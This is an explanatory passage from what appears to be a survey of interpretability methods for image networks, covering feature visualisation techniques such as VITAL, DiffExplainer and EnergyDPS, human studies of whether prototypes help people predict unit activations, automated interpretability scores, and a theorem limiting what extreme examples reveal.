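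The comparison uses sorted activations. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations are 0, 0, 1 and 7 for one reference image and 0, 1, 3 and 8 for another, from lowest to highest. Their averages are 0, 0.5, 2 and 7.5. If the optimised image has activations of 5, 6, 0 and 4, *VITAL* pairs its highest value with 7.5, its next highest with 2, and so on. The targets for the four positions are therefore 2, 7.5, 0 and 0.5, and the loss is the average squared difference:

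*((5 − 2)² + (6 − 7.5)² + (0 − 0)² + (4 − 0.5)²) / 4 = 5.875*

The optimisation reduces this loss over all channels in several layers. Doing so discourages repeated patterns, because the references have one strong activation here and the image has three. The resulting image is closer to a typical prototype than to an extreme one.

Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so an image can match the references well even if its parts are in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, and trouble with complex objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners. A viewer could mistake a jumbled cat for evidence that the network doesn't use the arrangement of a cat's parts.

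More seriously, the choice of references can hide what the network uses to recognise a class. *VITAL*'s basic objective for a class does not include the network's output for that class. If a network recognised zebras only by the grass around them, the references would still be photographs of zebras, and *VITAL* would probably still produce an image of a zebra.

To reduce this problem for units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching it. They also tried this for classes such as "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The basic picture includes the stem, while the picture made with relevance mainly shows the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off, since the whole mushroom is easier to recognise but the partial one is closer to how the network classifies.

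Measurements on ResNet-50 show how much the references matter. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ResNet-50 and CLIP assigned to the intended class. CLIP was not used to make the pictures.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fourier parameters | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| *VITAL* | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| *VITAL*, 20 reference images from other classes added | 99.9 | 47.3 |

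CLIP scored 69.1 on real photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, only slightly higher than on the pictures from *VITAL*. This result is better evidence of how recognisable the pictures are than of which features ResNet-50 uses, because matching photographs of a class should make a picture look like that class. When the researchers added photographs from other classes to the references, CLIP recognised far fewer pictures, but by this measure ResNet-50 still classified them correctly with as much confidence as before. A correct classification by the network under study therefore does not show whether the references have distorted a picture.

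People also found *VITAL*'s pictures easier to interpret. In one study, 58 participants rated them higher than pictures from other methods and described them in words closer to the true class names. Another 42 participants took a test like MACO's. For nine units inside the network, they were right 95.2% of the time with *VITAL*, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with ordinary Fourier parameters.

### Prompts to a diffusion model

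A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, often guided by a written prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimised the prompt instead of the pixels. The text enters the diffusion model as lists of numbers, one list for each word or part of a word. *DiffExplainer* adjusts at least one of these lists to raise the average score of the resulting pictures:

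*best prompt t = the one that maximises the average of s(G(z, t)) over random noise z*

The optimisation uses new noise at each step, so the prompt has to work for many pictures. The adjusted list does not have to match any real word.

For CaffeNet's class "bee", this procedure produced flowers without bees, whereas the generator used by Nguyen and colleagues still produced bees. For "dog sled", the procedure produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled, and for "flagpole", the American flag. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator could hide the classifier's reliance on context because it could produce only images that resembled its training images.

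The flowers are good evidence that the two priors can produce different results for the same class, but they don't establish which result is right. The diffusion model might associate flowers with bees independently of CaffeNet, or the search might have stopped at flowers because it found them first. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the random starting point and that the optimisation sometimes gets stuck on unclear images. A direct check would be to give CaffeNet photographs of flowers without bees and measure its output for "bee".

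They also found flowers with a different classifier, a robust ResNet-50, when they restricted the search to real words. That search produced the prompt "a picture of flower cluster", so the flowers are less likely to be an accident of the search. But both classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so the association could come from its photographs, the diffusion model, or both.

A researcher can also fix part of the prompt. Starting it with "a texture of" or "a shape of" produces pictures of the textures or shapes that most raise a class output. These pictures help researchers study one property at a time, but they can't show which property matters more, because a prompt starting with "a texture of" will produce a texture even if the classifier relies mainly on shape.

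In a user study, 100 computer science students rated from 1 to 5 how well generated pictures resembled highlighted parts of real images. *DiffExplainer*, which uses a diffusion model, averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for pictures made by changing the pixels of a photograph. The diffusion model's pictures may have had an advantage simply because they were clearer.

### From one image to a distribution

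All these methods have to balance high scores against natural-looking images. Zhou and colleagues propose a precise way to do so. They start with *p*, the distribution of natural images, and look for another distribution, *q*, that changes *p* as little as possible while reaching a required average score *m*. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

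*KL(q‖p) = sum over all images of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))*

Among all distributions with an average score of at least *m*, the one with the smallest divergence has the form

*q(x) = p(x) × exp(βs(x)) / Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and *β* depends on *m*. If *β* is zero, *q* equals *p*. As *β* increases, images with high scores become more likely.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image: plain ones, striped shirts and close-ups of zebra skin. With *β* = 1, the formula gives:

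| Image | *p* | *s* | *p* × exp(*s*) | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 42.6% |
| Striped shirt | 0.09 | 2 | 0.665 | 31.5% |
| Zebra skin | 0.01 | 4 | 0.546 | 25.9% |

The average score rises from 0.22 under *p* to 1.66 under *q*. Taking only the maximum would give zebra skin every time, with a score of 4 but a KL divergence of 4.6 instead of 0.9. It would also hide that shirts activate the unit, so a viewer might name the concept "zebra" when "striped" would be better.

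The distribution *q* is not necessarily easier to interpret, though. In this example, more than 40% of the pictures drawn from it would be plain and unrelated to the concept. Raising *β* to 2 would cut their share to less than 3%, but the share of shirts would also fall, to about 14%. The account gives the best distribution for a chosen average score, but not which average score is most useful to a viewer.

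### What is wrong with the alternatives

Zhou and colleagues use this account to criticise three older approaches. They treat top examples as the result of counting only images that score above a cut-off as evidence. When high scores are rare, most images above the cut-off are only just above it. In the example, a cut-off at 2 leaves only shirts and zebra skin, and 90% of those images are shirts. The average score is 2.2 and the divergence from *p* is 2.3. Setting *β* to about 1.2 gives the same average score with a divergence of only 1.5, because it keeps some plain images and gives zebra skin more weight.

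They also argue that a cut-off is unstable, because moving it slightly adds or removes images abruptly. In a simulation with a two-dimensional space of inputs, they slightly raised the average score from 7. This moved 3.5% of the probability when they used a cut-off and 1.9% when they used *β*, a small difference in absolute terms. The criticism applies less directly to a display of the nine highest-scoring images, because these are not a random sample of the images above a cut-off.

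Their main objection to optimisation is that it returns the peak of a distribution, and the peak may not resemble typical members. In the two-pixel example, the peak with the smoothness penalty is (1.5, 0.5). If we drew images at random from the same distribution, the second pixel would be darker than mid-grey in about a quarter of them, but a single optimised image doesn't show this variation.

The problem gets worse as the number of pixels grows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is made up of 150,528 numbers. If each independently follows a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most likely image is uniformly grey, but almost every image drawn at random is full of noise.

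Using prompts restricts *q* to distributions that some prompt can produce. If an SAE feature responds to a curve with a particular thickness and angle, there may be no prompt that describes the curve precisely enough. Zhou and colleagues argue that *DiffExplainer* and DEXTER, a later method that also uses prompts, are therefore better suited to class outputs, which have names, than to features inside a network. This limitation also applies to the lists of numbers that *DiffExplainer* adjusts, because they still pass through the part of the diffusion model that processes text.

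Adding a class output or a caption to the score may make the image show that addition more than the feature. Zhou and colleagues generated images that matched a fixed caption increasingly closely, while keeping the activation of one SAE feature between about 16 and 18. The images changed greatly even though the activation stayed in that range.

### Sampling with EnergyDPS

It is impossible to list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as an approximation to *p*. Their method, EnergyDPS, guides it with the score while it removes noise:

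1. Start from random noise.
2. At each step, let the diffusion model estimate the finished picture.
3. Calculate the score of this estimate and its gradient with respect to the current noisy picture.
4. Remove some noise, and shift the picture along the gradient by an amount proportional to *β*.

Repeating the process with different noise gives different pictures. Under certain conditions, the pictures follow the distribution *q*, with the diffusion model's distribution in place of *p*. No prompt limits what the score can express, but the pictures still depend on what the diffusion model has learned.

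The main test used a version of DINOv3, a vision network that researchers often use as a starting point for other tasks. The team trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one layer and picked 100 random features with high activations. For each feature, they made four pictures with each of three methods, tuned to reach similar scores. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, were not told which method had produced the pictures. They described what the four pictures had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clear the shared concept was.

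| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| *DiffExplainer* | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS got the highest ratings from the people and the AI models, and the raters' descriptions of its pictures also agreed slightly more. But this is a pilot study in a preprint, with only four human raters. The raters judged clarity and did not have to predict which new images would activate a feature. Four attractive pictures of birds could get a high rating even if the feature responded to the sky behind them. The raters also compared only generated pictures, so the ratings do not show whether EnergyDPS is clearer than top examples.

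A prior based on natural images can also hide unnatural evidence that the network uses, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If *p* is zero for an image, *q* is zero too, however high the score. Rare images can still appear if their scores are high enough. In the three-image example, a fourth kind of image with a probability of one in 100,000 and a score of 10 would make up about 9% of *q*. With a probability of one in a billion, it would almost never appear.

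Evidence such as the JPEG compression traces that misled ProtoPNet could disappear in this way. If the diffusion model treats such traces as unlikely, EnergyDPS may show a clean bird even though the network relies on them. An optimisation with a weaker prior might include the traces, but they could look like noise to a viewer.

### Visualising a diffusion model itself

In the methods so far, the diffusion model helps to draw pictures of another network. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) made optimised images for units inside a diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, optimises the latent because optimising the pixels was about ten times slower and made checkerboard patterns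 more likely.

A diffusion model processes the same picture at many stages, from almost pure noise to almost finished, and a unit can respond to different things at different stages. The researchers therefore choose up to three stages where the unit or SAE feature is most often among the most active. They make a separate picture for each stage, and can add the amount of noise the model would normally receive then.

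The starting point mattered more than usual. Without an initial picture, optimisation produced fine noise for every unit and feature the researchers tested. They therefore had the diffusion model generate a picture while they artificially increased the activation of the unit or feature, which is called steering, and began the optimisation from that picture. The optimised image can keep traces of this starting picture. For a feature that otherwise produced human figures, one of the three stages gave plain images that resembled the starting picture and activated the feature much less than images from the other stages did.

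The researchers compared individual channels with SAE features from the same layer. Most channels gave unclear optimised images, such as mixtures of eyes, paws and feathers, while many SAE features gave recognisable ones. One SAE feature produced diagonal strokes from the top left to the bottom right. Its top examples showed many different subjects but shared this diagonal arrangement, which would have been hard to notice without the optimised images.

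The two versions used different regularisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For channels, the best settings included a blurred gradient and penalties on differences between neighbouring values. For SAE features, Szokalski and Modrzejewski dropped both and added a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the latent close to their normal values. They chose all the settings and evaluated the results by eye alone.

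For one SAE feature, stronger regularisation changed a muddy texture into a clear picture of a cable. The suggested explanation is that the regularisation helped the optimisation escape a poor local maximum. The feature's top examples also showed cable-like structures, which supports this explanation. Without those examples, a viewer could not tell whether the cable came from the network or the regulariser.

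## Do prototypes help people predict what a network responds to?

Asking people to predict what activates a unit can show whether their interpretation is correct, which the clarity ratings in the DINOv3 study could not. Suppose a unit's prototypes all show ripe strawberries, but the unit responds to anything red with small dots. If viewers were asked whether a red dress with white dots or an unripe green strawberry activates the unit more strongly, they would probably choose the strawberry and be wrong.

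*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation by this kind of prediction, made on new inputs:

*usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)*

The second term matters because people can often predict better than chance without any explanation.

In the usual test, people see two images and choose which one activates a unit more strongly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 80% would then mean knowing the answer in 60% of trials, and 65% would mean knowing it in 30%. Real participants also have hunches, so this is only a rough guide.

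### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first test of this kind for units inside an image network. They used Inception V1 and made optimised images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each unit, participants saw nine images on one side of the screen that activate it strongly and nine on the other that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly, then learned whether they were right.

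The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with image networks, and covered 45 units. Accuracy was 92 ± 2% when the surrounding images were photographs, 82 ± 4% when they were optimised images, and close to 50% without any (the ranges are two standard errors). With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline for judging optimised images.

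A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied how many images people saw. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the main comparison online with 260 crowdworkers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Images shown for each unit | Photographs | Optimised images |
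|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Nine strong, nine weak | 92 | 82 |
| Second experiment | Nine strong, nine weak | 91 | 72 |
| Second experiment | One strong | 73 | 64 |
| Online repeat | Nine strong, nine weak | 84 | 65 |

Photographs did better every time, by 9 to 19 percentage points. The row for a single image is important because many publications show only one optimised image per unit. (The abstract gives 65% for this case instead of 64%.)

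Experience made no significant difference. The second experiment included ten experts and 13 lay people, and both groups did better with photographs than with optimised images. The choice of units also made little difference. Researchers had picked nine of the 45 units in the first experiment because their optimised images looked easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher for these units, but the difference was significant only when the results for photographs and optimised images were pooled (p = 0.035).

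Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how intuitive the optimised images of three units were as explanations for photographs. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, although the same people predicted activations well above chance. Asking people whether an image makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict activations.

But people can predict correctly without a clear idea of the concept. Participants said they relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. Some ruled out the wrong photograph by matching it to the weakly activating images. Correct answers often surprised the researchers, who could not see how participants had reached them.

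### Is the comparison fair to optimised images?

One objection is that photographs have an advantage when the test images are photographs too. If a unit responds to dogs and most dogs in ImageNet stand on grass, both the examples and the correct answer may show grass. A participant could then pick the correct image by matching the grass, even if grass has no effect on the unit.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. They add that advocates of optimised images see it as a strength that these images are free from the limits of natural ones, because this is supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. Their reply is a good defence of the task as a measure of practical usefulness, but it does not show that photographs help people identify the cause of a response, since people could also succeed by matching the grass.

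The optimised images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable content.

The design also made the task as easy as possible. With nine images on each side, the strongly activating test photograph came from the top 110 of 50,000 and the other from the bottom 20. The accuracies are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what people could achieve with two ordinary photographs.

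### Covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation separates the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim in 2021 with a different task. They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a response should predict correctly how the response changes when part of the cause disappears.

Participants saw a photograph that strongly activates a unit and two copies of it, each with a different square covered. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives an activation of 10, which falls to 2 when the square covers the dog's head and to 9 when it covers some grass. The correct choice is the copy with the grass covered. If all the example photographs show dogs on lawns, participants may not be able to tell from them whether the head or the grass matters.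 An optimised image that contains only a dog's face should show that the head matters.

The squares were 90 pixels wide, in photographs 224 pixels wide, and had the average colour of the pixels they covered. A program tried every position and chose the two that left the activation highest and lowest. The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, who served as experts, and covered 18 units of Inception V1. The main analysis included 50 crowdworkers who had passed attention checks for each of five conditions:

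- nine optimised images;
- nine photographs;
- five photographs and four optimised images;
- nine photographs, blurred except for the square that mattered most to the unit;
- no examples.

Accuracy without examples was 60 ± 3%. With optimised images it was 67 ± 4% according to the results section and 68 ± 4% according to the abstract. The other three kinds of example gave 66–67%. Accuracy was significantly higher with each of the four kinds of example than with none, but did not differ significantly among the four. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

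Examples therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points, and the kind of example made little difference. This gain may exaggerate how much people learned about each unit. Without any information about the unit, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave an accuracy of 63%, and so did always choosing the copy in which the square covered a more uniform area.

The results don't support the claim that optimised images are better at isolating causes. But photographs didn't have the clear advantage here that they had in the other task. Some of that advantage may have come from cues such as grass, which help people match two photographs but not predict the effect of covering part of an image.

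The task may also have been too coarse to reveal differences between examples. The partly blurred photographs marked the important region, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Each square covered 16% of the image, enough to hide both a dog's eye and much of its face. The test therefore could not show whether people had learned that a unit responds to the eye and not to the whole face, which is the kind of distinction optimised images should help with most. People also tended to be more accurate when the two copies differed more in activation, and in some trials they differed little.

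### Using both kinds of picture

A more modest defence of optimised images is that people should use them alongside photographs. Borowski and colleagues trace this suggestion to *Feature Visualization*, and some of their own results fit it. For one unit, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs and four with optimised images, while for another unit the scores were reversed. With so few answers, chance may explain part of these differences, but the two kinds of picture could have different weaknesses.

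The condition that combined five photographs with four optimised images tested this defence directly. People were no more accurate with this mix than with photographs alone. But the optimised images replaced some of the photographs, so the condition doesn't show what happens when people see optimised images in addition to nine photographs. None of these experiments tried the combination in the task with two different photographs, where the choice of examples mattered more.

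Participants who saw unaltered photographs, with or without optimised images, agreed with each other more than participants who saw only optimised images. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The highest average was 0.40. The researchers suggest that people use natural images more consistently because these images are more familiar.

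### Larger and newer networks

These experiments all used Inception V1, which is small and old. Larger networks could be easier to interpret, because they have more units and so may rely less on superposition. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, so they may use more familiar features.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task with two different photographs. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

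When the examples were photographs, people were about 80% accurate for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and two newer designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did worse. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, although the networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Units within a network differed much more in how easy they were to interpret, but the researchers could not use how often a unit was active, or how concentrated its activation was, to predict which ones people would find easy.

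Photographs again helped people more than optimised images did in all seven networks for which the researchers made both. They left out optimised images for the two vision transformers because they found no sound method of making them. Optimised images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist noise designed to fool it than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more for both.

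The settings may have put optimised images at a disadvantage. For each unit, a program searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph. The rule was the same for every network, but a strong diversity term can add irrelevant details to the images.

Participants' confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all networks when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw optimised images. A viewer's feeling of having understood an optimised image is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation is right.

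### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing 767 units with people cost about $12,000, so testing every unit of many networks this way is impractical. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with a program that compares images. The program uses DreamSim, an image-similarity measure built from several vision networks and adjusted to match human judgements.

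For each test photograph *q*, the program calculates

*Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples*

If *q₊* is the strongly activating photograph and *q₋* the weakly activating one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

*p = σ(α × (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)))*

Here *σ(t)* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability, and *α* sets how strongly the program responds to differences in similarity. Suppose *q₊* has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while *q₋* has 0.35 and 0.45. Then *Δ(q₊)* is 0.3 and *Δ(q₋)* is −0.1. If *α* is 5, *p* is *σ*(2), or 88%. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs.

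The researchers set *α* using 5% of the units that people had already tested. Across all the tested units, the scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Random variation in the human answers would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. For network averages, the correlation was 0.98.

They then used the program to make predictions about new units. In both Inception V1 and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units and showed them to 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85. This is better evidence than agreement with old data because the predictions were made before the new participants were tested.

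Experiments with people are necessary to test whether prototypes help. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared several measures of explanation quality with the results of such experiments, and found that measures calculated without people did not reflect what helps people interpret a model.

Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with Inception V1 the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The researchers also tracked a ResNet-50 during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while its classification accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learned simple detectors for colours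 and shapes, then replaced them with more complicated ones.

A high score does not mean that a unit is useful to the network. Even before training, the ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour. The program comes close to reproducing human accuracy just by comparing images, with no description of a unit's concept. People may therefore also succeed by matching appearances, without working out what the unit responds to.

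### SAE features and later studies

Sparse autoencoder features are meant to be easier to interpret than units, so they should do better on such tests. Zimmermann and colleagues used their program to make a first comparison on one layer of a vision network, and found no systematic difference between the layer's own units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. They call the analysis exploratory, and it didn't involve human participants. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found sparse autoencoder features clearer than channels in a diffusion model, but they judged only how the pictures looked.

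For language models, automated tests have largely replaced tests with people. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations, and the feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to simulate the activations. Delphi, a later system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by asking only whether a given text activates the feature. Like the tests with people, these tests measure prediction, but the predictions come from a model using a written description rather than a person who has looked at examples.

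Some recent studies with people still measure how prototypes look. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clear a set of examples is, how similar two concepts are and whether a set mixes several meanings. Its user studies compared these measures with human perception. A match would support using the measures to sort examples, but it would not show that the examples help people predict what a network responds to.

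The 2025 study of *VITAL* tested prediction using photographs with different parts covered. Even with images made using ordinary Fourier parameters, participants were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 67% for optimised images in the 2021 experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from which units, photographs or covered areas were chosen. *VITAL*'s own images led to higher accuracy still, but because the method imitates the activations of real patches, that improvement is partly due to real examples.

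### Less extreme photographs

The tests so far mostly used photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version of the task on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with image captions. They kept the examples from the extremes but took the two test photographs from less extreme parts of the range. At the first step, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning that it activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet photographs did.

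This is still a strong response, since only about 12,000 of 1.2 million photographs would activate the unit more. Yet accuracy with photographs as examples fell sharply, and accuracy with optimised images fell to nearly 50%. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test optimised images.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to something else just below. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations they examined formed a single smooth peak. But a unit that responds very strongly to cats and a little less strongly to cars could also produce a smooth curve, if the two ranges overlap. The curves they show are also for 15 units of Inception V1, which was not one of the two networks in the harder task.

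Some units that people found easy with the most extreme photographs became much harder with less extreme ones, while others did not. A high score on the easy task therefore did not reliably show which units people would still understand on the harder one.

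## What do prototypes leave out about ordinary images?

Top examples and optimised images show what scores highest on a unit, but most photographs score much lower. To predict those lower scores, a viewer has to guess how the unit behaves below its maximum, and knowing what produces the maximum helps less than one might expect.

### What the extremes determine

Suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness *x* between 0 and 1, and two units score it as *x* and *x*¹⁰. Both units give a black pixel their lowest score, 0, and a white pixel their highest, 1, so they have the same prototypes. But at a brightness of 0.9, one unit's score is 0.90 and the other's is 0.35, and we can't tell from the prototypes which unit gives which score.

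Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They assume that the viewer has ideal prototypes, the exact images with the lowest and highest scores (*x*min and *x*max), and knows their scores (*s*min and *s*max). These four facts are together written *Φ(s)*. The viewer can then use any rule *D* to predict every image's score from *Φ(s)*.

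One very simple rule is to guess the middle of the range, (*s*min + *s*max)/2, for every image. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule *D* and every function *s* of such a kind, there is a function *s′* of the same kind with the same extremes, *Φ(s′) = Φ(s)*, for which

*largest error of D over all images ≥ (s′max − s′min) / 2*

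The proof needs only two functions. With one pixel and scores from 0 to 1, let the first function stay at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1. Let the second rise in a straight line to 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and then stay there. At 0.5, the first score is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches mean that each function reaches an extreme at many points, but tilting them very slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the gap.)

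Geirhos and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the viewer only predicts whether an image's score is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows what the extremes guarantee when the viewer already knows what kind of function the unit is.

| Kind of function | Score, even approximately | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | No | No |
| Neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
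| Function made of straight pieces | No | No |
| Monotonic | No | No |
| Convex | No | No |
| Function with a known limit on steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| Affine, several inputs | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

In a monotonic function, brightening pixels either never lowers the score or never raises it. A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Convexity narrows the possibilities a little, so the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

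The effect of limiting steepness is easiest to see in an image with one pixel, where the score has to rise from 0 to 1 as the pixel's value does. If the slope can never exceed 1, the score must rise in a straight line, so the scores at the two extremes determine every score between them. If the slope can reach 2, both functions from the proof are possible again. The nearly invisible noise that misled ProtoPNet showed that image networks can be very steep. A lower limit on steepness is associated with resistance to such noise, which is consistent with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that optimised images worked better for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one.

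An affine function is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. It seems too simple to cause trouble, but two pixels are enough. With brightnesses *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, take the scores

*(3a − b + 1) / 4 and (a − 3b + 3) / 4*

Both scores are 1 when only the first pixel is white and 0 when only the second is. When both pixels are white, the first score is 0.75 and the second is 0.25.

A regulariser can help here. In the earlier two-pixel example, where brightness had no fixed limits, the penalty on extreme pixels made (3, −1) the best image for 3*a* − *b*. The same penalty would give (1, −3) for *a* − 3*b*, so a viewer could tell the two functions apart and even read their weights from the images. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make affine functions predictable in this way. But this works only if the function has the same weights for every image, and a deep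 network's response to each pixel depends on the rest of the image.

### How much this implies about trained networks

The theorem covers the worst case, guaranteeing that a misleading function exists but not that training produces one. For trained networks, the proof chooses a distribution of training data to suit each counterexample, so it doesn't specifically concern networks trained on ImageNet. The theorem also uses the largest error over all possible images, most of which are noise. A rule could be badly wrong about some kinds of noise and still work well for photographs.

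Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that each one extends to a large family of similar functions. They leave open how often such functions arise in practice, which would require a detailed understanding of the functions that training produces from real data to answer.

People can predict activations better than chance from optimised images, and this is compatible with the theorem. A viewer might assume, for example, that a unit's score falls gradually as images look less like its prototype. If this is true of most units in real networks, the viewer will usually be right. The theorem implies only that some possible unit has the same prototypes but doesn't fit the assumption. However, a viewer can't tell from the prototypes alone whether a given unit is an exception.

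The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used data from earlier human experiments on 84 units of Inception V1. They began optimisation from each unit's top examples and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would never change. People tended to do better on units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and performance, but the correlation weakened when later steps were included. A second measure of linearity, how far the optimisation strayed from a straight path, had no relationship with performance. Geirhos and colleagues regard the result as very preliminary.

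A model's builder can also deliberately alter the model's optimised images while barely changing how it behaves on photographs, so these prototypes may not reflect how the model treats ordinary images.

### Optimised images inside the network

A more direct test is to compare the activations that optimised images and photographs produce in an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues did this for Inception V1, using units in the last layer because each corresponds to a known class. If an optimised image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

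They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each, with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They then measured the similarity of activations in each layer by rank correlation, which is high when two images produce their strongest and weakest activations in the same places. For each layer, they compared three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class, with average correlation *r*same;
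- two photographs of different classes, with average correlation *r*different;
- a photograph and an optimised image of the same class, with average correlation *r*optimised.

Their main measure puts the third result on a scale set by the other two:

*(r*optimised *− r*different*) / (r*same *− r*different*)*

If the three correlations were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the result would be 0.2. It would be 1 if optimised images resembled photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resembled those photographs no more than photographs of unrelated classes do.

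In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the value stayed close to 0. The activations from an optimised image of a cat were therefore hardly more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than the activations from a photograph of an aeroplane were. The similarity increased only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

Low similarity in the early layers is the least surprising, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues are more concerned about the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond to parts of objects. The low similarity there is evidence that an optimised image can appear to show a cat's ears and paws without activating the units that respond to ears and paws in photographs, contrary to what a viewer may assume.

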